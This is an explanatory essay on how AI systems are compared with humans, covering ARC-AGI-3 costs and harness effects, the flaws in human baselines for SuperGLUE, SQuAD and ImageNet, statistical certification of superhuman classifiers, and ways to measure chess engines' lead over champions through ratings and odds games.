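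*AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes a similar case in poker. In limit Texas hold'em, the rules fix the size of each bet, and a program called Cepheus became practically unbeatable at it in 2015. No-limit hold'em uses the same cards but lets players choose how much to bet. Human professionals won more chips than the program Claudico at that version in the same year, although the margin was too small to rule out chance. Machines did not win clearly at it until Libratus beat four professionals in 2017, so the change in betting rules delayed them by about two years.

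### Performance and competence

In several of these cases, a bad score may reflect either a lack of ability or just bad test conditions. The psychologist Chaz Firestone addresses this problem in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), using a distinction from linguistics. Competence is the knowledge or ability a system has, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. For example, people lose track of a very long sentence because their memory is limited, even though they know its grammar.

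Firestone argues that researchers should remove such obstacles before concluding that humans and machines differ in ability. They can give the machine a human limit, such as blurred vision at the edge of an image, or give the humans a machine's limit, such as a fixed list of permitted answers. If neither works, they can give humans and machines different tasks that test the same ability.

People can suffer from unfair conditions too. On the ImageNet test, which has 1,000 categories of pictures, a Microsoft system had an error rate of 4.94% in 2015, compared with a reported human rate of 5.1%. Some of the human errors occurred because the person didn't know the right category existed, which is little evidence of poor eyesight. The system led by only 0.16 percentage points, so a few such errors could have decided which came out ahead.

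ARC-AGI-3 allows a direct test of Firestone's distinction. Before OpenAI published its article on the harness, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had examined why the two models failed. ARC Prize collected the models' reasoning from every public game they had played, wrote a correct strategy for each game, and had AI coding tools look for where the reasoning went wrong. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it can't show whether a model is bad at learning or keeps losing its notes, because either problem would leave a record of confused play.

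OpenAI's experiment could separate competence from performance because it changed the memory settings and kept the model the same. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 25 points without any new training, so at least that part of its shortfall was due to performance. The remaining 62 points could be due to a lack of competence or to other obstacles that nobody has found. How much we can infer about competence from a low score depends on how thoroughly researchers have looked for such obstacles.

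High scores are also ambiguous. Astra's 99.9% shows that it has the competence if the stored reasoning counts as part of Astra. ARC Prize holds that an AGI should manage with its own notes, so the test also measures the ability to write good notes. Firestone's distinction doesn't determine what belongs to the system and what belongs to its conditions. In a comparison with humans, there is a good case for counting the stored reasoning as part of the system, since everybody counts a person's memory of the last minute as part of the person. It is harder to justify including a code interpreter on that ground.

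### A verdict that flips when cost counts

Whether GPT-6 Astra is superhuman at ARC-AGI-3 depends on the budget. At the maximum effort setting in the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. If performance is measured by actions and cost is unlimited, Astra is clearly better than the median person who finished a level.

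That run, the cheapest of Astra's published runs, cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game. The human testers cost at most about $18 per game, including a bonus for finishing, so hiring one person for each of the 55 games would cost about $980.

With the human budget of $980, Astra could play three of the 55 games. Even if it played them perfectly, it would score between 5% and 6% overall, because the other 52 would count as zero. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score about 48%. That estimate is for the public games, which ARC Prize made easier, but the human score on the non-public games would have to be far lower for Astra to win.

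A tester could also equalise the budgets by spending more on the human side. For $315, the tester could hire about 17 people for each game and keep the best attempt. The best of 17 would almost always use fewer actions than the median player, so Astra's lead would shrink and might disappear.

It is fairer to compare the price of an AI service with the fee paid to a human than with the energy used by the brain, and an employer would make the same comparison. ARC Prize suggests that the brain's energy is a closer equivalent to the cost of AI, and puts it at 0.067 cents per game. This would make the human advantage enormous, but the figure covers only the brain's energy, while the price of a commercial service also covers chips, buildings and staff.

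ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost because ARC Prize considers solving problems with few resources part of intelligence. On that view, the result at equal budgets is the one that matters, but it may change as prices fall. Astra's price would have to fall by a factor of about 18 to match the human fee. The price of scoring about 88% on ARC-AGI-1 fell by a factor of 6,800 between o3 and Opus 4.8.

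## Building a human baseline for a benchmark

Before testers can equalise the conditions, they need a human baseline, which consists of a human score to compare with and the procedure that produced it. To build one, they draw a sample of items, recruit and train people, set the pay and the time allowed, combine the answers, mark them against the ground truth (the answers the benchmark counts as correct) and work out the margin of error. A mistake at any step can make a system look superhuman when it isn't, or hide the fact that it is.

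*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) traces these steps for SuperGLUE and SQuAD, two sets of English reading tests. The leading systems in early 2023 were models trained specially for the tests, while ChatGPT got 58% on a task where the human baseline was 100%. Leading models have since moved beyond both tests, but the mistakes are still easy to make.

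The best system scored above the human baseline on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks. The table shows five of the ten.

| Task | Items people answered | How researchers combined the answers | Humans | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 100 | Majority vote of five | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| MultiRC: picking every correct answer about a passage | All 166 | Majority vote of four | 81.8 | 89.6 |
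| RTE: whether one sentence follows from another | 500 | Majority vote of five | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC: whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 300 | Average of individual scores | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| COPA: choosing the likelier cause or effect | 100 | Majority vote of five | 100.0 | 99.4 |

### Items, people and pay

Systems answered every item in each test, but on most tasks people answered only a sample, which for BoolQ was about 3% of the items. A random sample gives the right score on average, but any one sample may be easier or harder than the whole test. SuperGLUE could have removed this problem with little extra work by also reporting the systems' scores on the items that people answered.

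The whole test is also a sample, drawn from everything the skill covers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 17.1% contained any items chosen at random. One of its examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. AIME questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

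For six of the tasks, the SuperGLUE team hired online workers, gave them practice items and kept those who scored at or above the median, so the baseline describes the better half of the workers who tried. Some baselines come from only one or two people. For MATH, a set of competition problems, *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) cites about 40% for a computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics, and 90% for a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Whether a system that scores 70% beats the human baseline depends on which of them is used.

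Known pay on SuperGLUE ranged from $3.60 an hour, for the reading task ReCoRD, to $23.75, for the six tasks that the SuperGLUE team handled itself. The systems had their largest leads over humans on MultiRC (7.8 points), where the pay is unknown, and ReCoRD (4.7 points). Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay reduced the human scores. This is plausible, but the tasks differ in many other ways, and nobody gave the same task to similar groups at different rates of pay. Time was also short for workers on the first version of SQuAD, who earned $9 an hour and had 24 seconds to find each answer in a paragraph.

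Participants also need to know what counts as a good answer. Cunningham describes an experiment in which raters preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. The raters had explicit criteria and the model had learned from human ratings, but the human writers apparently had no incentive to meet those criteria.

### Combining and marking the answers

Suppose five people each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Taking their majority vote raises the human baseline from 80% to 94%. Real people tend to miss the same questions, which makes the gain smaller, but the baseline still measures a group rather than an individual. The WiC baseline is an average of individual scores, which ranged from 79% to 82%. People outscored the systems even so, and a majority vote might have widened their lead.

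The first version of SQuAD treated one worker's answer as the human attempt and the other workers' answers as correct. The strictest score counted only exact matches, so a worker who highlighted "in 1997" could lose the point if the others had highlighted "1997". The best system beat the human baseline by 8.3 points on this score. A model trained on thousands of these answers can learn how much text workers usually highlight, while a person new to the task has to guess.

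Some of the ground-truth labels were wrong. According to one BoolQ passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the benchmark's answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "true". On one MultiRC question, "mass of the object" is marked correct and "the object's mass" incorrect. A careful reader loses points on such items, but a system trained on examples with the same labeling habits and errors may gain them.

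Most of these faults favoured the systems, though voting and the exclusion of weaker workers favoured the humans. Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance. They add that nobody could claim people were still better either without a properly designed comparison.

### The margin of error

If people answer a share p of n randomly chosen items correctly, the 95% margin of error is roughly

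margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 95% on 100 items, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05/100) = 0.043, or about 4 points either way. Reducing it to one point would take about 1,800 items. On BoolQ, the human score of 89% has a margin of 6 points, so the best system's lead of 3.4 points could easily be due to the choice of items. On RTE, the lead of 2.4 points barely exceeds the human margin of 2.1, and picking the best of many systems tends to inflate the lead.

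The formula gives the perfect human score on COPA a margin of error of zero, which can't be right. People who answer 97% of such items correctly in the long run still have about a 5% chance of getting 100 in a row right. The true human rate could therefore be lower than the best system's 99.4%.

The formula accounts only for chance variation from the test items. Another group of people might also score differently, and with few participants this can matter more than the items. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which 15 experts average 62% on a test. The confidence interval for that average is 51.7% to 72.3%, so a system that scored 70% would not clearly be ahead.

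### One person's error rate on ImageNet

The human error rate of 5.1% on ImageNet, which Microsoft's system narrowly beat in 2015, came from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. He practised on 500 images and labelled 1,500 others, at about one a minute. For each image he could name five of the 1,000 categories, and his answer counted as an error if none of the five matched the benchmark's label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015) reports the experiment. A second person, who practised on 100 images and labelled 258, had an error rate of 12%. If that had become the official human score, systems would already have been superhuman in 2014.

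Karpathy made about a quarter of his errors because he was unfamiliar with the list of categories. The margin of error on his score is 1.1 points either way, about seven times Microsoft's lead of 0.16 points. The comparison therefore couldn't show that the system was better than Karpathy, let alone better than people in general.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) later estimated that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for most comparisons, are wrong. Many other images show several objects, although the benchmark accepts only one. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels for the validation set and found that the best models agreed with them slightly more often than the original labels did. This may slightly overstate the models' accuracy, because people checked candidate labels that models had proposed.

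Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) ran a much better human test in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They trained five people and counted every category that correctly described an image. Even in 2020, five years after the announcement of superhuman performance, only the newest models were about as accurate as the best of the five. People were 4 percentage points more accurate than the best model on the 590 categories of inanimate objects, so the models made up the difference on animals and plants, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog.

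### How a model can outdo the people who labelled its examples

A model that learns from human labels can become more accurate than the people who wrote them. The simplest reason is that random mistakes cancel out. If different labellers slip up on different images of a cat, a model trained on all of them still learns that most cats bear the label "cat". Cunningham lists four further reasons:

- **Specialisation.** A model can learn about children's scans from paediatric radiologists and about animals' scans from veterinary ones, and so know more than any one of its teachers.
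- **Interpolation.** It can combine what different people know to answer a question that none of them could.
- **Better assumptions.** It may find a regularity that people missed, such as a cycle in their own astronomical records.
- **Tacit knowledge.** People can often recognise a good summary or picture without being able to make one. A model that learns to predict their judgements can search for something they would rate highly.

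Cunningham derived these from a formal model but found little direct evidence for them in 2023. One reason is that human labels are usually also the test's ground truth. Suppose again that people get yes-or-no questions right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, and that one person's labels are the ground truth. A perfect model scores 80%, because it is marked wrong wherever the labeller made a mistake. A second person scores 68%, because the two agree when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%). The model scores higher, but its score doesn't show that it is perfect. Researchers have often treated the rate of agreement between people, here 68%, as the best a machine could do, which in this case is 12 points too low.

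Mistakes that people share are worse than individual ones, because they can end up in the answer key. As in the CheXNet study, anyone who corrects such a mistake then loses marks, so people can get a perfect score while a better system scores lower.

For some tasks, human judgement defines the correct answer rather than approximating it. A sentence means roughly what competent speakers take it to mean, so no system could understand English better than all of them together. A system could still agree with the majority more consistently than most individuals do, and Cunningham accepts this as superhuman performance in a weak sense.

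Random labelling errors do less harm if the aim is only to rank two systems. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove that, with a fixed number of labels, collecting one label each for many items is better than taking majority votes on fewer. Suppose two systems are right 90% and 85% of the time, and each label is 80% accurate. Single labels shrink the measured gap from 5 points to 3, while majority votes of five labels shrink it only to 4.4. But single labels cover five times as many items, which cuts the random error by a factor of 2.2 and more than makes up for the smaller gap. Single labels are therefore better for ranking the systems, but they don't show how often either is right, which a comparison with humans requires.

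### Certifying a system without knowing the right answers

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proposes a way to show that a system is more accurate than its labellers even if nobody knows the true answers. The method is to calculate the highest accuracy that people could have and the lowest that the system could have, then check whether the system's minimum exceeds the human maximum. Suppose five people and a model each mark 10,000 film reviews as positive or negative.

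1. **Limit the human accuracy from above.** On average, two of the people agree on 81% of the reviews. The square root of 0.81 is 0.90, so the average person is right at most 90% of the time.
2. **Limit the model's accuracy from below.** The model agrees with the majority vote of the five people on 93% of the reviews, and this counts as its minimum accuracy.
3. **Compare the limits.** The model's minimum is 3 points above the human maximum.
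4. **Allow for luck.** With N items, the chance that a measured rate exceeds the true rate by t or more is at most exp(−2Nt²), and the same holds for falling short. Lower the model's 93% and raise the people's 81% until the two limits meet, then add up the chances of errors that large. Here they come to about 0.1%, so the confidence is 99.9%. With 2,000 reviews it would be only about 58%.

The first step works because two people who are both right must agree. Suppose each is right with probability p, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right. Then both are right at least p² of the time. Since they agree on 81% of the reviews, p² is at most 0.81 and p is at most 0.90.

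The second step assumes that when the majority is wrong, the model is more likely to give the true answer than any particular wrong one. With only two possible answers, this means the model is right on at least half of the reviews that the majority gets wrong. The 93% includes cases where the model repeats the majority's mistakes and excludes cases where it corrects them. If corrections are at least as common as repetitions, the model's true accuracy is at least 93%.

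The square root in the first step is only an approximation. If one of two people is always right and the other guesses, they agree half the time, and the method puts their average accuracy at no more than 71%, though it is actually 75%. Xu and colleagues also give a strict limit, which counts each person as agreeing perfectly with themselves. In the film example, this raises the human maximum to 92.1%. The model is still ahead, but confidence in its lead falls from 99.9% to about 11%.

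The same problem affects their results for real benchmarks. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, a model called SemBERT agreed with the human labels on 91.9% of 10,000 items. The approximate human maximum of 87.9% gave a confidence of 99.99%, but the same calculation with the strict maximum of 90.4% gives only about 70%. On a test of film reviews with five grades from very negative to very positive, no model came close to passing.

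Whether models repeat human mistakes is a more serious question. In the version of their paper published in 2023, Xu and colleagues call the second assumption mild because even random guessing satisfies it. But a model trained on human labels may have learned the labellers' errors. Xu and colleagues tested the assumption with images in which people had to find the most common colour or shape. It held there, but those models had no human errors to copy because they had learned from computer-generated images whose contents were known. SNLI models learned from human labels, and on several tests of this kind models do surprisingly well even when they see only one of the two sentences, because the workers' wording reveals the answer. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions on a small set of items with reliable answers. Even if the assumptions hold, the method shows only that a model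 outperforms the average labeller, not the best one.

### When nobody can score higher

A ceiling effect occurs when a test can't separate performers because they all score at or near its maximum. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, AI systems and 7 of the 666 contestants reportedly got full marks. The systems therefore outscored 659 of the world's best school-age mathematicians, but we can't tell from the scores whether they are better than the other seven, because nobody could get more than 42 points on the six problems. A single perfect score barely distinguishes someone with a 90% chance of solving each problem, who would get one 53% of the time, from someone with a 99% chance, who would get one 94% of the time.

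Sometimes the human baseline is already the maximum score. People scored 100% on COPA, so no system could have beaten them. Errors in the ground truth lower the highest score a performer can get by answering correctly. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a performer who is always right scores 95%, and anyone who scores higher has matched some of the errors.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes how tests reach this state. An item separates two performers best if its difficulty is close to their level of ability. As systems improve, they all solve the easier items, and the differences in their scores come from the few that remain hard. If two systems solve the same 95 of 100 items, their ranking depends on the other five. Esposito and Zhang expect replacements to become steadily more expensive, because only a few experts can write questions at that level. The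 steep rise in cost is an assumption of their model, but the Olympiad makes it easy to believe, because systems already solve all its current problems and a harder exam would need ones they can't.

### What benchmarks and developers report

Many benchmarks have no human baseline. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from conference papers from 2018 to 2024, and 32.4% compared their results with a human score. Only 16.0% used a margin of error or a statistical test for any comparison. A claim of superhuman performance requires a human score, although benchmarks that exist only to rank models can do without one.

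Current tests of professional knowledge usually get their baselines from specialists, who often answer only the questions in their own field. For its Virology Capabilities Test, which covers solving problems in laboratory work, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave virologists questions matched to their specialities and let them use the internet. The virologists averaged about 22%. On this and similar benchmarks, a score above the experts' is a warning sign, because it suggests that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

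McCaslin and colleagues wrote the STREAM standard for the reports in which developers publish such results. If a report uses a human baseline, it should give

- the number of people, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them, including anything likely to bias the sample
- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty
- any differences between their test and the model's, such as fewer questions or questions only from their own field
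- how the testers got the best performance out of them.

A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical, and offer another point of comparison. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could comply fully while describing a poor baseline.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports date from spring 2025, before the standard came out, so they don't show whether developers follow it now. Google's report compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, they found that Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and possibly level with them on the other three.

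A difference in test format complicated even this repair. On the virology test, the experts had to select every correct statement, while Gemini had to choose only one answer from a list. o3 took both forms, on slightly different sets of questions, and scored 59% on the easier single-answer form and 44% on the form the experts took. It therefore led the virologists by about 22 points on their form of the test. Using the 59% from OpenAI's report would have made the lead look like 37 points.

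## Measuring how far chess engines are above the champions

Chess engines have been stronger than the champions for about twenty years, but how much stronger is still an open question. A tester can measure the gap by looking at game results, by judging the quality of the moves, or by removing pieces from the engine's side until the score is even. These methods measure the gap in different units, and only the last still produces close contests between people and engines.

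### Two rating lists with few games between them

The strongest engines are rated about 3700, and Carlsen was rated 2837 in 2025. These ratings are not on one scale because they come from separate pools, groups of players who play almost only each other. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a news report on a match between a grandmaster and an engine, gives an engine rating above 3600 and Carlsen's rating at the time as if they were on the same scale.

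Regan and Haworth (2011) point out in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* that Elo ratings have no absolute meaning, because the formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 200 points to every engine's rating would not change the predictions for games between engines, but it would increase Carlsen's deficit from 863 points to 1,063 and lower his expected score in 100 games from 0.7 points to 0.2. Only games between people and engines can show which deficit is more accurate.

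Such games are now rare unless the engine has a handicap. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* describes one match on even terms. Tang, a grandmaster, played 44 games against an early version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by playing against itself. He won one game and drew six, which gave him 4 points to Leela's 40. A ratio of ten to one corresponds to a lead of 400 rating points. Changing the result of a single game would move this estimate by about 50 points, to 454 if Tang had lost the game he won, or to 357 if he had won one of the games he lost.

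The problem gets worse as the gap widens, because near-certain wins carry little information. Suppose an engine beat a champion 100–0, and the champion's only realistic hope was an occasional draw. With a lead of 800 points, the engine would have about a 14% chance of that score. With a lead of 1,200 points the chance would be 82%, and with a lead of 2,000 it would be almost certain. The score would show with 95% confidence that the lead was at least 730 points, but it would set no upper limit. Playing ten times as many games and winning them all would raise the minimum by only 400 points.

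Draws compress the top of the rating scale, because the more often the best engines draw, the fewer points an improvement adds. Lichess reported a six-game match in which Leela and Stockfish 10 drew five times. If an engine never lost to its nearest rival, won 10 games in 100 and drew the other 90, it would score 55–45, which would put it only 35 rating points ahead.

Organisers can spread the ratings out again by choosing unusual openings. According to The Spectator's *Robot Wars*, Leela beat Stockfish 52½–47½ in the 2020 final of a leading engine championship, which corresponds to a lead of about 17 rating points. The games began from hand-picked openings, and *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal* attributes the number of decisive games to that selection. From the normal starting position, the same two engines would probably have drawn more often and finished closer together. The gap between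 two engines on a rating list therefore depends partly on the starting positions testers choose.

### Rating the moves instead of the results

An intrinsic performance rating (IPR) is a chess rating based on the quality of a player's moves. It allows comparisons between players who never met, including those who died before Elo ratings existed. It also uses more data than a rating based on game results. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, notes that a professional may play only 50 games in a year, but that 30 important decisions per game give a sample of 1,500 moves.

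An earlier study of the world champions compared each of their moves with the one a chess program rated best. Regan and Haworth also considered the alternatives, because the best move is harder to find when four others are nearly as good than when every other move is terrible. Their method, with Regan's later changes, has five steps.

1. **Evaluate the moves.** The engine Rybka 3 searches each position to a depth of 13 and puts a value, in pawns, on up to 50 possible moves. The method skips the first eight moves of a game, repeated positions, and positions in which either side is more than three pawns ahead.
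2. **Scale the differences.** People are less careful about small losses when one side is already well ahead, so a given loss counts for less there. In an even position, a move that loses b pawns has a scaled difference δ of ln(1 + b).
3. **Fit the player.** Two numbers describe the player's choices. The sensitivity, s, is small for someone who notices slight differences between moves, and the consistency, c, is large for someone who rarely makes bad mistakes.
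4. **Set a standard exam.** With the player's s and c, the model predicts the average error per move that the player would make on a fixed set of positions from world championship events between 2005 and 2007.
5. **Convert the error into a rating.** A straight line, which Regan fitted to the games of players with known ratings, turns the average error into an IPR.

For the third step, let p₀ be the chance that the player chooses the best move and pᵢ the chance of choosing another move whose scaled difference is δᵢ. Then

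pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ), where yᵢ = e^(−(δᵢ/s)^c)

and the chances for all the moves add up to 1. Suppose an even position offers just two sensible moves, one of which loses 0.65 pawns, so that δ is 0.5. With the values that Regan fitted to players rated 2700 (s = 0.078 and c = 0.502), the better move has a chance of 86%. For players rated 1600 (s = 0.165 and c = 0.431), the chance is 76%. A single choice reveals very little about who is playing, which is why the method needs hundreds of them.

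The predicted average error falls from 0.0883 for players rated 2200 to 0.0572 for players rated 2700. Regan's line through these levels is

IPR = 3571 − 15413 × average error

An average error of 0.0572 gives a rating of 3571 − 882, or about 2690, which is close to the 2700 rating of the players who produced it. An average error of zero gives 3571.

The rule works well on large samples. In the strongest tournaments up to January 2012, the players' average rating was 2760, and about 52,000 of their moves gave an IPR of 2742. IPRs from single events are much less reliable. In the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Kasparov, the combined IPR was 2588 for the first nine games and 3002 for the next twenty. The players, whose official ratings were around 2710, are very unlikely to have improved by 400 points during the match. The later games were shorter, with about 41 analysed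 moves each instead of 65, so they probably contained fewer difficult decisions.

### The rating of perfect play

Perfect play never worsens the theoretical result of a position. If it corresponds to zero error, the rule seems to put its rating at 3571, which would make an engine rated 3700 better than perfect. But Regan puts perfect play under 3600 only as measured by Rybka 3 at depth 13, which is an important qualification.

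Zero error means the player always agrees with the judge. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped design Rybka 3, had estimated its strength at a similar depth, and Regan and Haworth used his estimate to rate their judge at 2650 to 2700, weaker than the best humans. Someone who copied the judge's first choice on every move would make no errors and receive an IPR of 3571, while playing at about 2700. A perfect player would get a lower IPR than the copyist, because some excellent moves would differ from the judge's choices and be scored as errors. The line is also based on players rated between 2200 and 2700, so reading it at zero error extends it almost 900 points beyond the data.

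An engine's listed rating can exceed 3571 without contradiction because the 3571 figure depends on human games and Rybka's evaluations of them, while the 3700 rating depends on results between engines.

Regan also offered an argument that doesn't rely on a judge. If a player rated 2800 can draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent, their expected score is 0.01 per game. This corresponds to a rating gap of 798 points, so the opponent's rating can't be above 3600. The logic is sound, but nobody knows how often a grandmaster would draw. If it were only one game in 500, the limit would rise to 4000.

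By 2025, Regan had more data, but his estimates of the rating for perfect play disagreed more. University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), the notes of a seminar he taught, gives the ratings found by extending different trend lines to zero error. Games from the second half of 2024 gave 3193, a curve through the games of January 2025 gave roughly 3500, and online blitz gave over 4600, though on a website whose ratings run higher than FIDE's. Extending the share of moves that match the engine's first choice to 100% gave a rating above 5000. Matching the engine on every move is an odd standard of perfection, since even leading engines, searching as deeply as his did, prefer different moves from one another in about a quarter of positions.

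According to the notes, all these figures are doubtful because the engine analysis behind them has a strength of about 3100 to 3200 and can't reliably separate better moves from worse ones above 3100. The analysis can still distinguish human from computer play in most cases. It can therefore show that an engine plays better than a champion, but it can't measure most of the gap between them.

Regan prefers to start from the idea of a top-class strategy, which scores at least 25% against every possible opponent. A 25% score corresponds to a deficit of 191 rating points. If Stockfish 17 is top-class, which he considers plausible when it varies its moves a little, no player can be rated more than about 200 points above it. He treats 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range for the rating of perfect play. The weak point is the 25% assumption, because nobody can test it without a perfect opponent.

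Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, reaches the top of the same range with a shorter argument. Friedel, who co-founded the chess software company ChessBase, reasons that chess is a draw and that a strong enough player can always force one. No opponent could beat that player, however much computing power it had, so ratings must level off. He estimates that this happens around 4000. The article's curve flattens at 4000, but ChatGPT drew it because he had asked for a curve of that shape, so it isn't further evidence. One reader replied that he had calculated a limit of about 3800 around 2010, from how draws become more common as engines improve, and that 3700 might be more accurate.

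Almost everyone thinks chess is a draw with perfect play, though nobody has proved it. If it is, Friedel's argument is a good reason to expect a ceiling on ratings, but it doesn't establish how high the ceiling is. Suppose the best engine has a rating of 3700 and plays 100 games against a perfect player. If the engine draws 90 and loses 10, the perfect player's rating is 3735. If it draws 50 and loses 50, the perfect player's rating is 3891.

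The phrase "the rating of perfect play" is also incomplete, in the same way as "nearby". If the starting position is a draw, many moves preserve the draw. One perfect player might choose among them at random and drift into slightly worse positions that even an ordinary engine could hold. Another might always choose the drawing move that gave its opponent the most chances to go wrong, and would win far more often. Neither would make a theoretical mistake, but their ratings could be hundreds of points apart and would depend on whom they played.

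### Taking pieces off the engine's side

In an odds game, the stronger side starts without one or more pieces. The handicap brings the score closer to even, so both wins and losses are informative. Leela's developers run several versions of the engine for odds games on the website Lichess, and strong players have tested them at many handicaps. Kaufman, the main judge of the results, is not independent of the project. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), he runs the odds bots on his home computers, selects their neural networks and adjusts their settings.

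The best evidence on slow chess comes from an event on 29 November 2025, which Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes. The human players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, and there was prize money for wins and draws. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 opponents at once on one computer. In the 31 games that Leela started without a rook, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against players whose ratings averaged 2166.

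Leela's performance rating, the rating at which its score would have been exactly the expected one, follows in three steps:

- **Score:** 18 + 8 × ½ = 22 points out of 31, so the humans had 9.
- **Rating difference:** 400 × log₁₀(22/9) = 155 points.
- **Performance rating:** 2166 + 155 = 2321.

With only 31 games, chance alone gives the estimate a 95% confidence interval of about 2220 to 2460. The 2321 figure may also be too low, because 12 of the 17 rook-odds players were aged 12 to 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings. Leela's performance rating against the nine titled players was higher, at 2417. Kaufman attributes this to Leela's settings, which assume an opponent strong enough to score 50%, so Leela often accepts an early draw that a weaker player is happy to take.

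Leela usually won by keeping the position complicated and gradually reducing its disadvantage until the human player made a serious error, not because the player immediately gave back the rook. Every player who beat Leela had an accuracy of at least 97% on Lichess's measure, and some players lost with 90% to 92%.

From these games and others, Kaufman estimates that an even match in classical chess would need a human rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. The rook-odds estimate is reasonably close to the results in Jerusalem. The knight-odds estimate has much less support from that event, because Leela played only two games at those odds, beating opponents rated 2463 and 2081. In the best public test, in January 2025, Joel Benjamin, a former US champion then rated 2473, beat Leela 4½–3½ at knight odds. He had an hour plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela always moved at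 once. Leela's performance rating in that match was about 2430, lower than Kaufman's estimate. The developers have improved its search since then, so 2600 may be right today, but eight games are too few to be sure.

| Handicap | Opponent | Time for the human | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara, March 2024 | Rapid and blitz | 3–7 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang, late 2024 | Rapid and blitz | 9½–4½ |
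| Knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 3½–4½ |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 9½–4½ |
| Rook | Grandmasters from the world's top 50, 2025 | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 44½–14½ |
| Rook | Players averaging 2166, November 2025 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
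| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 14–20 |

### How much the clock changes the handicap

Against top-50 grandmasters, whose ratings averaged 2714, Leela won 39 blitz games at rook odds, drew 11 and lost 9. Its performance rating was 2909, compared with 2321 in slow chess at the same handicap, so the longer time limit helped the humans by almost 600 points. Kaufman notes that the difference between blitz and classical play is usually estimated at about 500 points, so time may matter even more at odds than in ordinary chess.

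Liang's match shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Liang lost six and drew four of the games at three minutes plus two seconds a move. He won one and drew three of the other four games.

Nakamura is the hardest opponent to dismiss as weak, because he is one of the world's strongest blitz players. After losing 14–2 at knight odds, he played 14 games at rook odds, moving first in eight of them, and still lost the match. Kaufman (2025) says in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. Leela's lead over him shrank from 338 rating points to 130, although the bot had also moved to a faster computer between the matches. Before the second match, Kaufman wrote in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that rook odds were appropriate for Nakamura at this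 speed. That forecast was too cautious, so Kaufman's involvement in the project does not seem to have made him overestimate the bot in that case.

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. At first the players had three minutes and no extra time per move, and Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games. Kaufman then added one second per move. Xiong, whose blitz rating was above 2700, eventually won 20–14 after a losing first day. Several other grandmasters failed, and the next-best challenger lost 32–25. Another challenge, in which Leela starts without its two knights, opened on 21 March.

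Critics on the chess programming forum TalkChess objected that blitz results prove little because people make simple oversights in such fast games. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Kaufman (2026) accepts that the bot would perform several hundred points lower with long time limits. He chose blitz partly because titled players will not play many slow games for a small prize, and because secret computer help is harder to detect in slow games.

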